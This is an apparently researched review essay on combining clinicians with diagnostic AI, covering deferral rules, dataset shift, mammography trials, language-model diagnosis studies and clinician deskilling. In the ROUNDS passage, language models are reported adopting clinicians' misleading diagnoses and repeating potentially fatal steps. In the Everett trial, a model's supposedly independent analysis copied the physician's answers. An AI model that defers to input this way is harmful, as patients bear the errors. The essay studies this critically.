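Deferring to double reading would have reduced the number of women called back for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, with a third of the readings. Deferring to a single reader raised fewer false alarms than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, equivalent to missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues nevertheless describe it as more accurate than double reading.

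CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the algorithm was less accurate, although age was not one of its inputs. A confidence score can therefore reveal some weaknesses that nobody specified in advance.

The researchers then moved the mammography algorithm to an American screening centre whose patients it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. They retuned the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. With the retuned rule, CoDoC improved on both the algorithm and the centre's single readers, raising sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over the readers in one setting, and roughly halved the number of readings. This shows that deferral can work at a new site once the hospital has collected enough confirmed diagnoses there, but not that a rule tuned in Britain would have worked without retuning.

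Deferral also may not help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial systems but could not improve the two most accurate. To test whether the method was at fault, the researchers trained a more flexible version, with up to ten deferral zones, on the test answers themselves. Even this version barely improved on the two systems, so their confidence scores were almost useless for predicting when a radiologist would do better.

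All these results come from simulations based on decisions that clinicians had already made in their normal work. The clinicians did not know which cases an algorithm had singled out as difficult and did not see its advice.

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested deferral under covariate shift without local retuning. They used 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Two of their systems learned from training data when to defer, and five others deferred whenever a measure of the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They then checked whether accuracy rose on the remaining images, as it should if a system defers on the ones it would get wrong.

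One of the learned systems relied on a shortcut, deferring mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise to the images, it consistently deferred images it would have got right and kept ones it got wrong. Most of the uncertainty measures did better, but one also did badly. Small changes to a threshold could suddenly make a system defer everything.

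The study also included photographs from a camera that was not represented in the training data. None of the models classified these acceptably, so there was no point in testing deferral on them. If an algorithm fails on nearly every case from a new camera, the sensible policy is to send all of that camera's cases to clinicians. No clinicians took part in the study, so it measured only how deferral affected the algorithm's performance on the cases it kept.

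### Why a rule learned on old data can fail

A deferral rule depends on which cases the algorithm gets wrong and which ones clinicians get wrong, and either can change. If the rule sends clinicians only the cases with middling scores, and a new scanner causes the algorithm to make confident errors, clinicians won't see those errors. If the clinicians change, the rule may send them cases they no longer handle well.

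*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines changes in the human expert, using chest X-rays and a radiologist who becomes less accurate with fatigue. A standard rule kept deferring to the radiologist at an almost constant rate, while an adaptive one left more cases to the algorithm as the radiologist tired. One version of the adaptive rule has a separate setting for each stage of the working day, which suits predictable fatigue but not an unexpected change. Much of the theory does not cover such changes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, assumes that the distribution of cases stays the same in use and lists changes in expert behaviour as outside its scope.

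Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what a person can safely gain from an AI system when its quality is uncertain, for example because the system has changed or the case is unlike earlier ones. In their basic model, a person and an AI each estimate the same quantity, such as how severe a disease is. The person can easily check how closely the two sets of estimates agree, but checking how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth is much harder because it requires confirmed outcomes.

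If the person knew that relationship exactly, almost any new information in the AI's estimates would help. Without that knowledge, the person needs a rule that helps under every relationship that seems possible. Such a rule exists if the AI's estimates are sure to rise with the truth by some minimum amount, and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, a safe gain requires a better AI or a less accurate person. In the basic model, all this reduces to one comparison, where covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together:

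lowest plausible covariance of the AI's estimates with the truth > covariance of the AI's estimates with the person's

Suppose a clinician's estimates are scaled to be the best predictions they can make alone, and the algorithm's covariance with those estimates is 0.3. Using the algorithm cautiously is certain to help on average while the clinician can be sure that its covariance with the truth is at least 0.5. If a new scanner means the clinician can be sure only that this covariance is at least 0.2, no rule for using the algorithm is guaranteed to beat ignoring it, even though the algorithm may still be as good as before.

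An algorithm that closely agrees with a clinician is harder to use safely, even though the online workers in Lu and Yin's study relied more on models that agreed with them. Byun and Wilder had no clinical data, but they found that a language model's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with people's in one set of forecasts and 0.22 in another. Prompts that asked the model to think differently made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. The study did not test a deferral rule, but deferral after a shift involves the same problem, because a hospital can count disagreements between the algorithm and its clinicians long before it learns who was right.

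### Adjusting after every case

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps adjusting as conditions change. The clinician first lists plausible diagnoses. The AI system then removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones that the clinician left out. It uses separate thresholds for the two tasks, so it can require less evidence to keep a diagnosis the clinician listed than to add a new one.

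After each case, the system learns the true diagnosis and adjusts one threshold. If the diagnosis was on the clinician's list, it adjusts the threshold for removal:

if the system wrongly removed it: threshold rises by step × (1 − target error rate)
if the system kept it: threshold falls by step × target error rate

A higher threshold makes the system keep more diagnoses. With a step of 0.05 and a target of 2%, each wrong removal raises the threshold by 0.049 and each correct decision lowers it by 0.001. These changes balance out when the system wrongly removes one correct diagnosis in 50. If a shift makes errors more common, the threshold rises until they are rare again. The threshold for additions works the same way in cases where the clinician's list lacked the true diagnosis.

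In the long run, the error rates reach their targets no matter how the patients or the clinicians' habits change. But with the step and target above, the published guarantee ensures an average error rate within two percentage points of the target only after about 1,050 cases in which the clinician's list was right. Even when the average is near the target, the error rate can be high for a month. If the algorithm becomes useless, the system can meet its targets only by giving longer lists, which are safe but less helpful.

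The medical test used artificial patient records and simulated clinicians. When the simulated clinician listed up to two diagnoses, the list included the right one 87% of the time. After GPT-5's changes, that rose to 93%, while the average list shrank from 1.95 diagnoses to 1.65. With the weaker GPT-4o, it also rose to 93%, but the average list grew to 3.14. In a further test, the patients became steadily older, and the adjusting version's lists were again right more often than the simulated clinician's. That test revealed the true diagnosis after every case, which hospitals often can't do.

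### Who judges first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on the order in which the physician and the AI model analyse a case. They gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

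Physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% scored by physicians using only conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Cases also seemed to take slightly less time when the model went first, averaging 631 seconds compared with 688, though this difference could also be due to chance.

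These results favour showing the model's analysis first, but the model alone scored 87%, so clinicians usually benefited from being drawn towards its answers. The trial did not test what happens when the model becomes less accurate, which is when an independent human opinion would be most valuable.

Going second also affected the model. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. To get two independent opinions, a hospital must hide the clinician's answer from the model as well as the model's answer from the clinician.

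### The algorithm as critic

An algorithm can also act as a critic, which alerts the clinician only when it detects a problem in their work. Researchers at Ohio State University tried this in the 1990s with *expert systems*, programs that follow rules written by specialists. Such systems are brittle, meaning they can fail badly on cases their designers did not foresee. The task was to identify antibodies in a patient's blood, which laboratories do before a transfusion to avoid giving blood that the patient's immune system would attack.

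In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) found that technologists who worked with a critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer of four cases than those who worked without help. The results also showed a trend towards better performance on a case that the system's knowledge did not fully cover. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, an older paper by Guerlain and colleagues that went online in 2020, reports a pilot study with 32 technologists that compared the critic with a version that completed parts of the analysis on request. Users of the latter made 29% more errors.

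A plausible reason is that technologists who do the analysis themselves can compare their results with the computer's comments. But a critiquing system saves no work, since the technologist completes every case and then also has to deal with the criticism.

### What each arrangement costs

In independent double reading, two readers judge every case separately, and another clinician settles disagreements. One of the two readers can be the algorithm. The table applies each arrangement to the 1,000 cases in the deferral example, assuming yes-or-no diagnoses and independent errors. The range for the clinician who answers first and then sees the algorithm's answer is based on how clinicians handled disagreements in the bleeding and colorectal experiments. A second look at a disputed case counts as a reading, although it may be quicker than the first.

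| Arrangement | Right, 100 unfamiliar | Readings | Right, 500 unfamiliar | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 870 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| One clinician | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Deferral, advice hidden | 880 | 115 | 818 | 375 |
| Clinician first, then algorithm's answer | 848–896 | 1,278 | 824–843 | 1,350 |
| Clinician and algorithm separately, second clinician settles | 918 | 1,278 | 880 | 1,350 |
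| Two clinicians separately, third settles | 896 | 2,320 | 896 | 2,320 |

Deferral requires by far the fewest clinician readings, but it gives 62 fewer correct answers when unfamiliar cases become common. The drop is 38 when a clinician and the algorithm read cases separately, but this requires several times as many clinician readings as deferral. There is no drop when two clinicians read the cases and a third settles disagreements, because the example assumes that unfamiliar cases are no harder for people.

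Real readers are less independent than this. In British breast screening, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. Shared errors would remove much of the benefit of pairing a clinician with the algorithm. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the pair and the clinician who settles disputes would get about 868 cases right when 100 were unfamiliar, slightly fewer than the algorithm alone. When 500 were unfamiliar, they would get 820 right, barely more than deferral achieves with about a third as many readings.

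## Trials of clinicians working with AI, and the loss of skill

A clinician and an algorithm that make different mistakes could in principle outperform either one alone. In experiments, they usually don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, so Vaccaro and colleagues put all the results on a common scale:

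g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The effect size g measures a difference in standard deviations, so if the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a five-point lead. On average, teams of a person and an AI beat people alone by a g of 0.64, but they trailed the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

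The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the people were better, the team beat both, outperforming the people by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team trailed it by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When it was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

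These results don't show that a hospital team would do better than either its clinicians or its algorithm alone once the algorithm became less accurate than the clinicians. The meta-analysis compared different tasks and did not follow the same team through a change. The people in the bird experiment had never worked with a version of the AI that was better than they were, so they had no habit of deferring to it.

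Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better member alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, few of those experiments probably resembled work in a hospital, and the analysis does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

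### Breast screening

The strongest evidence from real care comes from mammography. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, in which radiologists chose whether to use AI for each mammogram. The researchers compared women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with AI to the other women in the study.

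| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised | Observational |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Screening sites | 4 | 12 |
| Mammography equipment | One type of device | Five vendors |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 |

MASAI's main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are found between a negative screen and the next one. They are a good test of screening because they include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval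 runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If screening had found just 11 more cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 77%. Many of the other 65 would probably have gone undetected for more than two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

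PRAIM's results depend more on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software for images it had already tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This put more of the cancers into the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data to account for which radiologists had read each image and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Before the adjustment, 44.5 per 1,000 women in the AI group were recalled for further tests, compared with 38.4 in the group without AI. Afterwards, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. The rise in cancer detection held up in several checks, including a test of the method on a sham intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect.

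The study also shows how much the human check contributed while the AI was working well. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists still referred 8,032 of these for discussion, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%.

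If a new machine made the AI tag more cancers as normal, radiologists could catch them at screening only by reading the images tagged as normal. Yet a hospital manager could reasonably conclude that radiologists need not read those images. Radiologists already spent less time on them, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for other images. Normal images are quicker to read, so the difference does not prove that the radiologists were careless.

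AI also helped radiologists find cancers they had initially missed. When a radiologist called an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because the system records the radiologist's opinion before any alert appears, a hospital could use it to count disagreements.

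Neither study tested what happens when conditions change. MASAI used one AI system and one type of device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and its subgroup results are for age, breast density and type of cancer. Conditions varied much more in PRAIM, which covered 12 sites and five equipment vendors, and the developer replaced the underlying AI models three times during the study. But Eisemann and colleagues broke down their results by age, breast density and screening round, not by site, vendor or version of the model. A good average across the 12 sites could therefore include a site where AI support made screening worse.

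Studies can report results separately for each site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on 115,973 past cases from five screening services, and found that the system's performance held up in all five despite differences in patients and practices. This is useful evidence about the algorithm alone, but it does not show how radiologists at each service would have performed with its help.

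MASAI and PRAIM also had no group in which AI made every decision, so they don't show that radiologists and AI together are better than AI alone. They do show that AI support can improve a screening programme, which is what most hospitals want to know.

### Physicians with language models

Two randomised trials of language models have included that comparison. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the earlier one, by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those with only conventional resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the later trial, by Everett and colleagues, the model alone also scored highest. Both results fit the pattern in the meta-analysis that teams do not reach the level of a stronger AI.

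Rare diseases may test how well physicians and models handle unfamiliar cases. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a system that combines a language model with a search of the medical literature. On 82 hard cases of hormonal disease, PULSE's first diagnosis was right 57% of the time. One senior specialist scored 66%, while junior specialists averaged 35% and residents 23%.

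Huang and colleagues report that physicians' accuracy declined as diseases became rarer while PULSE's remained stable, but their data do not establish that the two rates of decline differ. They sorted the diseases into three levels of rarity. With each step towards the rarest, the odds of a correct diagnosis fell by 31% for junior specialists and 22% for PULSE. Only the specialists' decline was statistically significant, but PULSE's was harder to detect because its figure came from only 82 answers, while the specialists' figure pooled answers from several people. At these rates, accuracy of 60% at the least rare level would fall to about 42% at the rarest for the specialists and 48% for PULSE.

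Five junior specialists then reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's answers, and all became more accurate. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of the errors where PULSE had disagreed with them. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with PULSE's wrong one.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, combined the answers of several language models, which often made different mistakes. In a test with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases, the system alone and physicians who used it both did better than unaided physicians. But Chen, Zhou and colleagues concluded that showing physicians the models' output is not enough for good collaboration.

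These studies suggest that models can fill gaps in a doctor's experience. They do not include a new disease, which would be missing from the medical literature too.

Clinicians can also mislead the model, as in *ROUNDS*. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 versions of eight language models 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models first worked alone, then received the same cases with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do their own analysis. In one condition, an expert's list contained the right diagnosis. In another, the list omitted it and recommended steps an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take.

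With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the answer was on the list. With the misleading list, they included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, but the loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 lost 10.4 without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with it, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing.

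The models also repeated misleading steps that could have led to a patient's death, according to clinicians' ratings. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps, GPT-5 with the most reasoning 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning 11%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for these steps from 32% to 5%. Lopez and colleagues also tested changes to the prompt in three models, and telling those models that the clinician was uncertain restored much of the lost accuracy.

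The study used prepared lists instead of live conversations. The problem would matter most after conditions change. For example, a doctor who has not yet recognised a new infection that resembles influenza might enter "influenza" as the likely diagnosis. A model that might have questioned influenza without seeing that entry may then agree with it, and the doctor could mistake the agreement for independent support.

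### Whether clinicians keep their skill

A clinician can take over from a failing algorithm only if they can still do the work unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among endoscopists at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can become cancer. The centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The date determined whether the software was on, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it.

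Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI software was introduced with those performed on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

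The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would make adenomas less common, but more of them were men, which would have the opposite effect. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex.

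It is also unclear how much the decline would harm patients. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and afterwards (0.063). They found six cancers before and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they don't suggest that the endoscopists began to miss the most dangerous growths.

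Even a real decline might not mean that endoscopists had lost ability. An endoscopist used to seeing markers may search less actively without them, and could recover within weeks. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called such changes "skill reallocation". They argued that when software reliably spots growths, endoscopists may sensibly pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials.

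A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The table compares the two periods without AI.

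| Endoscopists | Before AI | After exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither change in the Norwegian study was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the adjusted results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a small rise, so a modest loss of skill is still possible. The inexperienced endoscopists kept gaining practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

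The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on it. Their detection rate was 26.7% with AI, slightly lower than before, whereas the inexperienced group's rose to 39.5%. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which endoscopists may be most likely to miss when they search less carefully.

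*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a third study, with 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in the colonoscopies they did without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that people can improve for other reasons over such a long period. None of the three studies randomly assigned endoscopists to use AI or never use it. Together, they make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, but they cannot rule out a smaller or temporary one.

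### Why lost skill matters most when the algorithm fails

While an algorithm works well, it covers for a clinician who has become less skilled. Suppose an endoscopist and an algorithm miss growths independently, and the endoscopist removes every growth that either of them spots. Then

growths the team newly misses = endoscopist's loss of skill × share of growths the algorithm misses

The table shows an endoscopist whose unaided detection rate falls from 80% to 70%.

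| Algorithm finds | Team before the loss of skill | Team after the loss of skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of growths | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| 60% of growths | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| None (switched off) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

A hospital that measured only the team's results would see a change of one point, which it could easily dismiss as chance. It would not discover the other nine points until it switched the algorithm off, as the hospital in Michigan did with its sepsis alert. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend separately measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the software off.

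The calculation probably understates the problem because people do not search independently of the software. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. The absence of a marker seems to have made them less likely to see a cancer. The experiment was small and included many deliberately chosen errors, but it concerns automation bias before any skill has had time to fade. If lost skill also lowers the 71%, the two effects would add up just when the algorithm begins to miss more cancers.

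Loss of skill could also distort the trials. Budzyń and colleagues note that in many colonoscopy trials the same endoscopists treat both the group with AI and the group without it. If using AI makes them less careful when they work without it, the group without AI does worse than it would have before the software was introduced, and the AI looks more helpful than it is.

### The missing trial

No study described here used randomisation to compare clinicians, an algorithm and the two together before and after a real change. Such a trial is possible because hospitals schedule many changes in advance. If a group of screening centres planned to replace its mammography machines, researchers could randomise the order in which the centres switched, so that a bad month or a change in the patients would not be mistaken for an effect of the new machines. Before and after the switch, they would also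 randomly assign each woman to radiologists with or without AI support.

The algorithm would also read the images in the group without AI support, but nobody would see its answers until the trial ended. This would score the algorithm alone without letting it decide anyone's care. Some radiologists should never use the AI during the trial. Otherwise, those working without it might already have changed their habits after using it, as the Polish endoscopists may have.

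The main outcome should be how much accuracy each arrangement loses, with interval cancers included to count those that both the radiologist and the algorithm missed. Researchers should also record when radiologists first report a problem and when a drift monitor first detects one. Monthly counts of how often radiologists accept wrong advice and reject correct advice would show whether they become more sceptical as the algorithm gets worse. Regular tests without AI would measure their skill. Tracking recalls, reading time and delayed diagnoses would show the drawbacks of any gain in safety.

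The trial would have to be large. Suppose all the groups start with a sensitivity of 80%, and after the change it falls to 70% with AI support but stays at 80% without it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 540 women with cancer in each group in each period, or roughly 2,200 in all. At the rate of cancer in MASAI, that means screening about 300,000 women, nearly three times as many as in MASAI but fewer than in PRAIM.

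The researchers would also need a rule for stopping. If the algorithm started to miss many more cancers, they could not ethically keep using it just to find out how long the radiologists took to notice. An independent committee could monitor the confirmed diagnoses and end the use of AI at a centre when the number of missed cancers passed a preset limit. But confirming an interval cancer can take up to two years, so the committee would also need faster evidence, such as a second reading of a random sample of the images that the team had called normal.
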